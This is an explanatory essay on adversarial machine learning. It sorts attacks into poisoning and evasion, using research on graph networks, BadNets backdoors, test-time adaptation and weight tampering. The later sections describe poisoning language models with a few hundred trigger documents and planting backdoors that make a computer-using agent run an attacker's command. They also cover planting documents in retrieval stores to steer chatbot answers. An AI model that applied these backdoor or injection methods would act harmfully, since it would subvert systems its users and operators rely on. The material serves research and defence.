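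*S-GAP* (2026) distinguishes injection attacks from modification attacks on graphs whose nodes carry text. In an injection attack, every new link includes at least one fake node, and the existing nodes, links and texts stay unchanged. In a modification attack, the attacker rewrites the victim's text and changes the victim's own links. In both, the attacker tries to change the victim's label to any other class, so both are victim-specific and non-targeted, like Nettack.

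### When the nodes carry text

Cora's features record only which words a paper contains. Many newer systems use a language model to process each node's full text, and some also use it to make the prediction. An attacker can then write misleading text as well as add false links.

*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) measures the effects of changing a graph's text and links, separately and together. On Cora, GraphSAGE, a widely used graph network, was 86% accurate with features from a language model. Changing only the text lowered accuracy to 64%, changing only the links lowered it to 70%, and changing both lowered it to 40%. With features based on word counts, the combined attack lowered accuracy from 85% to 55%, so the network was 15 points less accurate under attack with the language model's features, though one point more accurate on clean data.

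Such an attack is harder to prepare if the attacker can't inspect the language model. According to *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), surrogates can't approximate the model's features accurately enough to be useful. The paper's attack instead generates many candidate fake nodes, each with its own text and links, then repeatedly combines and mutates the best ones.

Models that use a language model to make the prediction have their own weaknesses. LLaGA turns the area around a node into a sequence that follows a fixed template. Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, found that an attacker can severely reduce the model's accuracy by inserting malicious nodes into this template as placeholders. Another model, GraphPrompter, was more robust because it first passes the graph through a graph neural network. In *TrustGLM* (2025),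 attacks on the text alone succeeded against LLaGA on 47% of the papers tested in Cora.

*ZeroGAR* (2026) compares the two designs directly. Attacks on the text reduced the accuracy of models that predict with a language model by about a fifth, and that of models that predict with a graph neural network by 8%. A graph network can still use the text of neighbouring nodes, which the attacker hasn't changed. Among the models that predict with a language model and read the graph as text, those built on stronger language models lost more accuracy, over 22% for Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B compared with 16% for the older Vicuna-7B. The researchers suggest that a model which understands text better also relies on it more.

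## Why the timing of an attack is harder to fix on graphs

When an attacker alters a photograph and submits it to a trained classifier, that photograph was not in the training data. In a citation network, the papers a model has to classify are often already in the graph during training. A false citation added to one of them may therefore alter the model's input, its training data, or both.

### Old papers and new papers

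In transductive learning, as in Kipf and Welling's tests on Cora, the model trains on the whole graph, including the words and citations of the papers it will be tested on, but not their labels. In inductive learning, the trainer removes the test papers and their citations from the graph before training and adds them back afterward, as if they were newly published.

A graph convolutional network can classify a new paper with or without retraining, because its parameters apply to features and don't depend on the number of papers. DeepWalk, an older method, learns a separate list of numbers for every node, so it needs retraining before it can classify a new paper.

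### The argument that graph attacks are poisoning

Zügner and colleagues argued in 2018 that evasion is an unrealistic attack on models of this kind. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Node classification is usually transductive, so the words and citations of the test papers are part of the training data.
2. An attacker who alters a test paper therefore alters the training data.
3. The owner fits a model to the graph as it now stands, false citations included, before making predictions.
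4. An attack that assumes fixed parameters doesn't match this procedure, so the realistic attack is poisoning.

They kept the fixed-parameter attack only as a "simpler variant" of their problem. Others then made the same argument. The survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) classes most existing graph attacks as poisoning and notes that their node-classification tasks are transductive. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) write in *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* that evasion is hard because the model has seen every node during training.

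Step 1 is true of the benchmarks, which are fixed collections, but a working index of papers keeps growing. Step 3 is weaker still, because the owner of a graph convolutional network doesn't have to retrain it after every new citation. The old parameters also run on the new graph. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) disagrees with Zügner and colleagues and argues that evasion is easier to launch than poisoning because it needs only the test data. Its example is friend recommendation in a social network.

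Step 2 is more reliable. If the false citation is in the graph when training starts, the attack is poisoning, even if the attacker cares about only one test paper. Fang and colleagues define the timing by whether the victim model was trained on the clean graph or the altered one. By that definition, a single change can be both. If the owner retrains the model every Sunday and the false citation appears on a Monday, it is an evasion attack for six days and a poisoning attack once the model is retrained.

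### Alter first, retrain afterwards

Most researchers avoid the choice by measuring both. For each attack, Ngo and colleagues do the following:

1. Train a model on the clean graph and pick victim papers that it classifies correctly.
2. Use a surrogate to choose which links to change for one victim.
3. Run the trained model on the altered graph. An error counts as successful evasion.
4. Train a new model on the altered graph with the same settings, and run it on that graph. An error counts as successful poisoning.
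5. Undo the changes and go on to the next victim.

The attacker here keeps the surrogate's parameters fixed while choosing links, so it never solves the bilevel problem. Retraining only tests whether the effect survives. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes this as common practice for attacks on single nodes. Metattack instead computes gradients through training.

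In step 4, the false links influence the parameters the new model learns, and they also affect its prediction directly because they are still in the graph. With poisoned photographs, by contrast, the victim image can be clean. The success rate of a poisoning attack on a graph may therefore depend little on what the model learned from the false links.

### What survives retraining

Nettack's changes remain highly effective after the model is retrained, which is how the 99% error rate reported earlier for its direct attack on Cora-ML was measured. The same link changes also worked on DeepWalk, which learns from the links alone and has little in common with Nettack's surrogate. DeepWalk classified 82% of the victims correctly before the attack and 2% after it.

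The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues allows a direct comparison. These are the shares of victims that an undefended graph convolutional network misclassified after one change to the links:

| Graph | Attack | Trained on the clean graph | Retrained on the altered graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Nettack | 29.6% | 33.5% |
| Citeseer | Nettack | 28.1% | 36.4% |
| PubMed | Nettack | 33.7% | 34.1% |
| OGB-arXiv | SGA | 36.7% | 36.7% |

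Averaged over the three smaller graphs and four kinds of network, Nettack's rate rose from 27.8% to 32.5%. Retraining seems to help the attacker, but some of the increase may come from how the victims were chosen. The first model classified all of them correctly, but ten of every 50 only narrowly. A new model starts from different random parameters and would probably misclassify a few of those ten even on the clean graph, which the procedure doesn't check for.

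Results on Squirrel, a graph whose linked nodes mostly belong to different classes, fit that suspicion. With a defence called RUNG, all seven attacks had success rates below 3% on the fixed model and between 6% and 21% after retraining. Even the success rate of the crude method that uses no gradients rose from 2% to 11%.

OGB-arXiv has 169,343 papers, so one false citation can hardly change what a model learns from it. SGA's rates for this network were the same before and after retraining at every budget from one to five changes, so the false links must have nearly all their effect at prediction time.

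Attacks on the whole graph change hundreds of links, and there it matters more what the attacker prepared for. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, changed 5% of the links in Cora, where the network had an error rate of 18.2% without an attack:

| Attack | Prepared for | Error rate, fixed model | Error rate, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
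| Projected gradient descent | A fixed model | 28.0% | Not reported |
| Metattack | A retrained model | 22.7% | 29.6% |
| Min-max attack | A retrained model | 26.4% | 30.8% |

The min-max attack alternates between changing links and updating the model's parameters in response. Both attacks prepared for retraining did more damage than projected gradient descent when the model was retrained, and less when it was not. However, Xu and colleagues warn that their retraining method could leave the model with poor parameters, which alone would raise the right-hand figures.

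Whether an attack survives retraining can also depend on the random parameters the victim starts from. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked ProGNN, a defence that learns a corrected version of the graph together with the network's parameters. Changes prepared on one trained copy worked after retraining only if the victim started from the same parameters as that copy. Preparing the changes on several copies, using a random one at each step, removed this dependence.

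### A model that remembers the clean graph

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, object to evasion tests in the transductive setting for another reason. The defender has already seen the clean graph with all the test papers in it, and the only thing that changes afterwards is what the attacker alters. A defence can exploit this without recognising a single false link:

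1. Train any model f on the clean graph G, and keep a copy of G.
2. When an altered graph G̃ arrives, throw it away and load the copy.
3. Output f(G).

The attacker cannot change the predictions, so the error rate under attack equals the error rate on the clean graph. No defence using the same f can do better, because an attacker can always leave the graph unchanged. Gosch and colleagues prove that if f has the lowest possible error on the clean graph, this construction also achieves the goal of adversarial training, which is to minimise the error under the worst allowed attack.

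In the earlier example with five papers, the attacker links paper 1 to paper 3 to change its label from "theory" to "neural networks". The defence restores the old graph and still outputs "theory". But when a sixth paper is published, the stored copy doesn't contain it, so the defence can't predict its label. The defence also ignores every genuine new citation, yet it would still get a perfect score on a transductive evasion test.

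Nobody would deploy such a defence, but training can produce something similar by accident. In adversarial training, an attack alters the graph again at each learning step, and the model learns from the altered versions. Xu and colleagues had reported that this lowered the error rate on attacked Cora from 28.0% to 22.0% without raising it on the clean graph. According to Gosch and colleagues, Xu's method also included self-training, in which a first model guesses the labels of all the unlabelled papers and a second model learns from the guesses. Those guesses come from the clean graph and cover the test papers, so they give the second model information that the attack is supposed to hide.

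When Gosch and colleagues tested self-training and adversarial training separately, most of the gain came from self-training. Adversarial training added only a little, and without self-training it sometimes made the network less robust. They then used both methods, with a very strong attack, to train GPRGNN, a network that learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance. Its accuracy on Cora hardly changed under severe attacks because it had learned to ignore the links and match each paper's words to the guessed label. The attacker changed only links, so the words still identified every paper.

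To fix this, they remove the test papers before training and add them back for the attack. The table shows accuracy on Cora in this inductive test, under a whole-graph attack that uses the sampling method of Geisler and colleagues. Each attack budget is a share of the test papers' links.

| Network | Training | No attack | 10% budget | 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | Ordinary | 79.9% | 59.1% | 44.1% |
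| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 81.8% | 64.3% | 52.0% |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial | 79.9% | 71.9% | 66.3% |

Adversarial training helps on graphs, although the earlier evidence for it was poor. The benefit depends on the model. On Citeseer with the 25% budget, it raised GPRGNN's accuracy by about 18 percentage points but the graph convolutional network's by only 6. Gosch and colleagues suggest that the graph convolutional network has too little freedom to adjust how it combines information from neighbouring nodes.

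A model can still make some use of memory in the inductive test, because the training papers remain in the graph. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, point out that a model could undo changes to links between two training papers by remembering the original links. Their attack therefore changes only links with a test paper on at least one end. It uses no gradients. It starts with many random lists of links to change, measures the model's accuracy under each, combines the most damaging lists, makes some random substitutions, and repeats. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. The table above probably overstates worst-case accuracy, since its figures come from one of the attacks that EvA beat.

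Some researchers still use transductive tests, as Ngo and colleagues did in 2026. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) acknowledges that the transductive test is flawed but uses it anyway, because in the inductive setting the attacked papers also disturb the reference papers on which the method's guarantees depend.

Even with an inductive split, a model can still get a good score by discarding the links. When Ngo and colleagues tested GNNGuard, a defence that filters out links between dissimilar nodes, it removed every link in the Chameleon graph, and all the attacks had a success rate of zero. False links can't affect a network that uses no links, but the network also loses anything the genuine links would have contributed.

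### One attacker at both times

*Poisoning × Evasion* (Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann, 2023) studies an attacker who can change links both before and after training. The attacker can see the graph at both stages and knows the network's design, so it can train surrogate models, but it can only query the finished model. A single budget covers the changes at both stages. The attacker aims to lower accuracy on the whole test set, so the attack is indiscriminate and any wrong label counts as a success.

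They tried two versions:

- The sequential attack poisons the graph with half the budget, waits for training, and spends the other half on evasion. The poisoning stage takes no account of what will follow, but it can still leave papers closer to a wrong label.
- The joint attack runs a trial evasion attack inside every poisoning step and measures the loss on the resulting graph. It therefore looks for poison that makes the model easier to evade.

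The budget was 5% of the links. With a test set of 10% of the papers, that comes to roughly one change per test paper or more, a generous allowance. The table gives test accuracy after each attack, and the last column shows the better of the two combined versions:

| Network, graph and setting | No attack | Evasion | Poisoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network, Cora, transductive | 78% | 41% | 46% | 35% |
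| Graph convolutional network, Cora, inductive | 75% | 42% | 68% | 30% |
| Graph convolutional network, PubMed, transductive | 78% | 41% | 12% | 3% |
| Graph attention network, Cora, transductive | 69% | 22% | 48% | 29% |
| RGCN, a defended network, Cora, transductive | 74% | 44% | 74% | 52% |

The combined attack did more damage than poisoning alone in all 35 cases, but evasion alone did more damage than the combined attack in 11 of them, including the last two rows. An ideal attacker who could divide the budget freely would never do worse with both options than with evasion alone, because they could use the whole budget for evasion. The combined attack here split the budget equally, and the half used for poisoning was evidently wasted on networks that resist it.

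The first two rows support the suspicion that poisoning success rates on graphs depend heavily on links that are still in place at prediction time. Poisoning lowered the network's accuracy by 32 percentage points when the test papers were in the training graph, but by only 7 when they arrived later with clean citations (the inductive setting). Yet the combined attack was stronger in the inductive setting, so poisoning that does little by itself can still make the model more vulnerable to evasion.

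The results on PubMed are different. The model had only 60 labels to learn from, and Erdogan and colleagues suggest that poisoning cuts off the flow of information from those few labelled papers to the rest. An accuracy of 12% is well below the 33% that guessing among PubMed's three classes would give. Evasion became much harder as the test set grew, because the same number of changes had to cover more papers, while poisoning on PubMed weakened much less.

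### Attacks that know the defence

Most researchers who proposed a defence for graph networks tested it with changes prepared on an undefended network. Mujkanovic and colleagues examined 49 such defences, picked seven that covered the main approaches, and designed attacks on each using full knowledge of how it worked. They tested each defence against attacks made before and after training, aimed at either single papers or the whole test set.

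SVD-GCN replaces the table of links with an approximation that keeps only its main patterns. Nettack's false links mostly disappear in the approximation, so the defence looks strong. An attack designed for SVD-GCN calculates which links would survive, and tends to connect papers to nodes that already have many links. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the links reduced accuracy to below 24%. The first working version of this attack took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for the attack on Jaccard-GCN, which deletes links between papers with few words in common.

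Mujkanovic and colleagues compared results across budgets by plotting accuracy against the number of changes and measuring the area under the curve. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores links. The adapted attacks reduced this measure by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary graph convolutional network. The evasion tests were transductive, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion, because remembering the clean graph would have made the defences look better.

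When the target was the whole test set, the best method depended on the timing of the attack. Projected gradient descent was the strongest for evasion. For poisoning, the strongest were Metattack and Meta-PGD, a new attack that also follows gradients through training but can reverse its earlier choices. Both almost always did better than reusing changes prepared for evasion.

Defences performed better in the 2026 benchmark, but their effect differed between evasion and poisoning. Over the three smaller citation graphs and budgets of one to five changes, defences reduced Nettack's average success rate from 49% to 32% for evasion and from 54% to 24% for poisoning. Retraining on the altered graph therefore made the attack more successful without a defence but less successful with one, possibly because a defence active during training can learn to discount the false links. GNNGuard did best,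 with an average error rate of 5% for evasion and 6% for poisoning after a single change.

Those figures are for attackers who don't know which defence they face, which is the case Ngo and colleagues set out to measure. Mujkanovic and colleagues had included GNNGuard among the seven defences they studied. Their strongest attacks on it relied unusually heavily on deleting genuine links, which GNNGuard can't restore because it works by filtering out suspicious ones.

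## Attacks that do not fit one time

Two criteria, timing and dependence, distinguish poisoning from evasion. Under the timing criterion, an attack is poisoning if the attacker acted before the owner deployed the model, and evasion if the attacker acted afterwards. Under the dependence criterion, an attack is poisoning if the learned parameters depend on the attacker's data, and evasion if they don't. The criteria give the same result when the model is trained once and never changes again, as in the order-of-moves definition. For example, a mislabelled photograph in the training set is poisoning under both, and an altered photograph shown to the finished model is evasion under both. The criteria give different results for backdoors, models that keep learning, edited parameters and planted documents.

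### The sticker on the stop sign

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns in training and that makes it err when a trigger appears in the input. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a user who pays an outside company to train a network and tests the result on private images before accepting it. A dishonest trainer could do the following:

1. Copy some photographs of stop signs from the training set.
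2. Add a small picture to each sign, about the size of a Post-it note.
3. Label the copies "speed limit" and put them in the training set.
4. Train the network as usual and deliver it.

They tried this with three triggers on a network that sorts American signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs:

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the trigger labelled "speed limit" |
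|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A user who checked only average accuracy would probably accept all three networks, but checking each class might raise doubts about the bomb network, whose accuracy on speed-limit signs was 76%, compared with 88% for the honestly trained network. Gu and his co-authors also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

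The four-pixel classifier from earlier shows how a backdoor can leave the classification of clean images unchanged if we add a fifth pixel, which is black (0) in every clean image, and a fifth parameter, which starts at 0. The gradient for each parameter is a multiple of its pixel, so clean images never change the fifth parameter. The attacker adds cat images with a white fifth pixel (1) and the label "ambulance", and each one lowers the fifth parameter. Once it reaches −3, a white fifth pixel changes the lead of "cat" from 0.5 to −2.5. The lead is still 0.5 when the pixel is black, as long as clean cat images offset the poison's effect on the other four parameters.

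### One wrong class or a shift of every class

Gu and colleagues compared two kinds of backdoor on handwritten digits. A single-target backdoor makes the model mislabel one digit as another, such as labeling every 7 with the trigger as a 1. They tried all 90 pairs, and at most 0.09% of the images with the trigger failed to get the chosen label. An all-to-all backdoor makes the model label every digit as the next one, so a 3 is labeled 4 and a 9 is labeled 0. It failed on 0.56% of images.

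The all-to-all rule is harder to represent. In a linear model, the trigger adds a fixed amount to each class's logit, which is enough to force one class. To turn each digit into the next, it must add more to the logit for 1 than to the logit for 0, more for 2 than for 1, and so on up to 9. But to turn a 9 into a 0, it must add more for 0 than for 9, which contradicts the rest. A network can only learn this rule by combining the trigger with the digit in its inner layers.

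Both kinds are targeted, because only one wrong label counts as a success for each image. Gu and colleagues also built a non-targeted backdoor by giving each sign with the trigger a random wrong label. The backdoored network correctly classified 1.3% of signs with a yellow square, compared with 82% for the network without the backdoor.

Backdoors are nevertheless usually targeted, probably because targeting adds so little work for the attacker. Evasion attackers can't change the model's class boundaries, and the class they want may be far from the original input. Backdoor attackers influence those boundaries through the training data. They have to label every poisoned image anyway, and using the same label each time gives the network the simplest rule to learn.

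Classified by timing, the stop sign attack is both poisoning and evasion, since the attacker poisons the network before deployment and adds the sticker afterward. Classified by what the attack depends on, it is only poisoning. That seems right, because the sticker has little effect on a network that hasn't been poisoned. But this classification ignores the sticker, and the driver would never notice anything wrong without it.

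### How many documents a language model needs

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to state the poisoning budget as a share of that text, which made large models look safe, since even 0.1% of their training data is a huge amount of writing. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They normally used 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount.

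Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. A poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger word, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the trigger to make the model write gibberish. To test this, they gave each model 300 clean passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of its output. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

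At every model size, the rise exceeded 200 with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The five-pixel classifier may help explain why adding clean text doesn't weaken the attack. Clean images don't change the fifth parameter, so a million of them undo no more of the damage than a hundred. The damage depends on how many learning steps push that parameter down. Souly and colleagues likewise suspect that a model needs a certain number of steps on poisoned text for the attack to work. In a further test, putting many poisoned examples into the same step made each one less effective.

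They found the same pattern in attacks with two other goals. One was to make a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The other attack poisoned a chatbot's fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run, to make it answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Increasing the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to this second attack.

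Gibberish is an easy goal, though, because any nonsense will do. That makes this backdoor closer to a non-targeted attack than the stop-sign one is. The researchers chose this goal partly because they could measure success without further training. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also points out that the number of documents was rarely the attacker's main problem, because getting any of them into the training data is harder. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

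Results from 2026 support the idea that the count matters more than the share, but the count itself varies a lot:

- In a fine-tuning experiment with 161 runs on one 4-billion-parameter model, *SilentCall* (2026) reports no working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples.
- *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of several strings that must all be present. With ten strings, most runs had not learned the rule after 10,000 examples.
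- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, set a harder goal. They wanted a model that operates a computer to run an attacker's command, even after clean training had turned it from a text predictor into an assistant. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% at every size they tried, in single runs.

Hu and colleagues succeeded when they poisoned 0.1% of the text, roughly 500,000 documents. With their more effective trigger, the 0.6-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of prompts, the 1.7-billion model on 52% and the 4-billion model on 93%. They trained all three models on the same amount of text, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the text, but it suggests that larger models are easier to poison in this way.

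Hu and colleagues' trigger was a kind of file path that could turn up in the victim's own requests, so the attacker might never have to act after training. This weakens the common claim, made by Vassilev and colleagues, that backdoors need control of both training and test data. With such a trigger, classifying the attack by when the attacker acts also gives a single answer, training time.

Whether a backdoor survives later clean training is less clear. Hu and colleagues found that their attack's success rate on the largest model hardly changed between the first stage of clean training and the last. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on people's preferences between answers switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor faded slowly under further clean training.

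### Models that learn from their inputs

Some models keep changing after deployment. In test-time adaptation, a classifier adjusts itself to each batch of inputs before labelling them, which helps when the new photographs are noisier or snowier than the training photographs. Wu, Jia and colleagues showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) that one user's images can change the labels the classifier gives to another user's images in the same batch.

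The simplest adaptation method recomputes the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its internal signals. Suppose a model labels an image "cat" if some signal is above the average for the batch. Four legitimate images have signals of 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the average is 5 and the model labels the last two "cat". If an attacker adds a fifth image with a signal of 15, the average rises to 7 and the image with a signal of 6 loses its "cat" label, even though nobody altered it. The other three legitimate images keep their labels.

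Choosing the malicious images is a bilevel problem with the same objectives as ordinary poisoning, but with adaptation in place of training. Wu and colleagues aimed the targeted attack at one victim image and the non-targeted attack at all the benign images in the batch. Many adaptation methods also take a learning step on the batch, but they mostly ignored that step when preparing the attack and tracked only the averages. This let them use the same projected gradient search as an evasion attacker.

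They tested batches of 200 photographs from ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with added noise, blur and weather effects. The table gives results for three of the six adaptation methods they attacked:

| Adaptation method | Victim gets the chosen label (10 malicious images) | Error rate on honest images, no attack | Error rate on honest images, 20 malicious images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputes the averages only | 99.5% | 48% | 79% |
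| Also takes a step towards more confident answers | 98.7% | 45% | 75% |
| Also takes a step that treats its own answers as correct | 96.5% | 43% | 70% |

The targeted attack succeeded against all six methods in at least 92.8% of trials with 10 malicious images, and in 58% to 81% with five. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10-C, 10 malicious images produced the chosen label only about a quarter of the time, and reaching 83% to 93% took 40.

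The attacker in these tests knew the model's current parameters, even though these kept changing, and could see every other image in the batch before submitting any. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) describes access to the current parameters as overly optimistic, and calls such attacks "test-time data poisoning".

Classified by timing, these attacks are evasion, since the owner has already deployed the model. But evasion of a fixed model affects only the inputs that the attacker alters, and here the attacker does not alter the victim's photograph. Classified by what the prediction depends on, the attacks are poisoning, which fits better, provided that the recomputed averages count as parameters. Wu and colleagues count them as parameters, but distinguish their attack from ordinary poisoning because it needs no access to the training data.

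Defining poisoning as an attack that happens before a system's release also excludes real cases. Vassilev and colleagues list three documented cases of poisoning, all carried out after release on systems that were still learning. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, until it misclassified that family.

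The timing criterion can be fixed by checking whether the attacker acted before the latest update instead of before deployment. It then gives the same classification as the dependence criterion in all three cases. This fix is less useful for attacks that span several updates. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that uses a trigger to make an adapting model mislabel only the intended victim. Earlier attacks of this type changed the labels of a whole class, which is easier to notice.

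### Changing the weights by hand

An attacker who can edit the model's file doesn't need any data. In the five-pixel classifier, they could set the last parameter to −3 and get the same backdoor without poisoning any images. Gu and colleagues' dishonest trainer may do this too, because the user sees only the parameters the trainer returns.

They tested a partial version. A user downloads a network with a backdoor for American signs and retrains its last layers on clean photographs of Swedish ones. Some neurons in the American network responded only to the trigger, and Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into them before the user's retraining:

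| Multiplied by | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no edit) | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The edit strengthened the backdoor but also lowered accuracy on clean signs, which a careful user might notice. The backdoor already existed before the edit because the neurons had learned from poisoned images to respond to the trigger.

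Vassilev and colleagues call direct changes to a model "model poisoning". Most published examples concern federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. A dishonest participant can send any changes they like. In another example, Dropout Attack, the attacker manipulates only the random choices made during training, which can make the model worse at recognising classes the attacker chooses.

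Neither criterion handles these cases well. If attacks are classified by timing, the same edit to a weight file is poisoning the day before release and evasion the day after. If an attack is poisoning only when the parameters depend on the attacker's data, the edit is never poisoning, because the attacker supplied no data. Calling it evasion would also be odd, since nobody has altered an input. If the dependence criterion covers everything the attacker does, and not only data, weight tampering counts as poisoning, along with the backdoors it can imitate.

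### Text planted where a model will look

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a store of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. An attacker who can put a document in the store can influence the answer without changing the model's parameters.

People still call this poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe PoisonedRAG, in which the attacker plants text to get a chosen answer to a chosen question, so the attack is targeted and victim-specific. In another attack, Phantom, a single planted document served several aims.

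If the attack is classified by time, the answer again depends on whether the attacker happened to plant the document before or after the chatbot's launch. If it is classified by what it depends on, it is evasion in both cases. That is correct as far as the model's parameters are concerned, and it is useful to the owner because deleting the document ends the attack, whereas a poisoned model needs retraining or replacing. In other respects, the attack resembles poisoning. The person who asks the question is not the attacker and has typed nothing unusual, and the document can mislead every later user who asks the same thing.

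Whether an attack is poisoning or evasion can depend on what counts as part of the model. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new item the label of the most similar example in its memory. Its training consists of storing those examples, so planting a false one is clearly poisoning. A chatbot's document store plays a similar role. Planting a document there is poisoning if the store counts as part of what the system has learned, and evasion if it counts as part of the input.

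Poisoning and evasion can also overlap. Anthropic mentions that someone could put a trigger phrase on a website so that a poisoned model produces gibberish whenever it retrieves that page. The attack works only if the model has the backdoor and reads the page.

### Where NIST puts them

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy sorts attacks by whether they happen during training or deployment. For models that generate text or images, training includes both the main run and fine-tuning.

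| Attack | NIST stage | Calendar | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a sticker | Training, with control of test data as well | Both | Poisoning |
| Attack on test-time adaptation | No entry in the index of attacks | Evasion | Poisoning |
| Weight tampering | Training | Depends on the date of the edit | Neither, unless it covers more than data |
| Document planted in a store | Deployment, as indirect prompt injection | Depends on the date of planting | Evasion |

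Although the taxonomy names its stages after times, it sorts attacks more by dependence than by when they happen. It puts model poisoning under training, even though it describes the attacker as modifying a trained model. It puts planted documents under deployment, whenever they were planted, in a group of attacks that hide instructions or false information in material the model will read. It defines poisoning as an attack on the training stage, and the three real poisonings fit that definition only if the stage resumes with every update.

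Dependence is the better criterion for backdoors and for models that adapt, because it identifies what the attacker corrupted. It also works for planted documents if the document store is not considered part of the model, and for weight tampering if the criterion covers more than data. Timing is not a better criterion for any of the four cases, but it helps show whether a check before release could have caught the attack, which dependence does not. Inspecting the model on launch day might reveal an edited weight or a backdoor, but not a document planted a month later or a batch of malicious images that has yet to be submitted.

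Dependence also has a weakness, because it is very easy to satisfy. The 100 poisoned documents that failed to create a backdoor still influenced the parameters a little, so the criterion identifies attempts at poisoning whether or not they succeed. It also does not cover the trigger or who has to supply it. Applying the criterion to each change separately, instead of to the attack as a whole, at least lets us classify the sticker as a change to the input of a fixed model.

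## What protection against one attack says about the others

A model that resists non-targeted attacks within a given budget also resists targeted attacks within that budget. No such rule connects evasion and poisoning, so a defence can stop one and do nothing about the other.

### One threshold, two kinds of attack

The nearest-mean classifier from earlier had training points at 0, 1 and 2 for class 0 and at 7, 8 and 9 for class 1. Its threshold was 4.5, halfway between the two means.

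A rule written in advance to always answer "class 0" resists both evasion and poisoning completely, because it ignores its input and any training data. But it is wrong about every member of class 1, so resistance is useful only if the model is accurate to begin with.

The nearest-mean classifier is accurate and has a wide margin. The training points closest to the threshold, 2 and 7, are 2.5 away, so an evasion attacker who can move an input by less than 2.5 can't change how any of the six points is classified. But a single poisoned point at 33, labelled 0, makes the classifier misclassify four of them.

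If the classifier uses the median of each class instead of the mean, taking the middle value or the average of the two middle values, the medians are 1 and 8 and the threshold is still 4.5. One added point labelled 0, however far out, raises the median of class 0 to at most 1.5 and the threshold to at most 4.75. Two added points, whatever their labels, can't push the threshold below 4 or above 5. An input at 5.5 therefore keeps its label, whereas one poisoned point at 10 changed it when the classifier used means. But an evasion attacker can still change that label by moving the input down by just over 1, as before.

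Guarantees that hold against poisoning and evasion separately can also fail when the two attacks are combined. The median classifier still labels its six original points correctly if an attacker adds any two training points, or if the attacker leaves the training data alone and shifts an input by less than 2.5. An attacker who does both can raise the threshold to 5 and then shift the input at 7 by 2.4, to 4.6, where it is mislabeled. Against both attacks at once, the guarantee covers only shifts smaller than 2.

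### Adversarial training

The standard defence against evasion is adversarial training, which Kurakin and colleagues define as training a model on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over w the average, over the training examples (x, y), of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; w)].

The inner maximum is the non-targeted evasion attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss comes from the altered inputs. Each learning step works like this:

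1. Take a batch of training photographs with their labels.
2. Attack each one within the budget, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent on the current model.
3. Take an ordinary learning step on the altered photographs.

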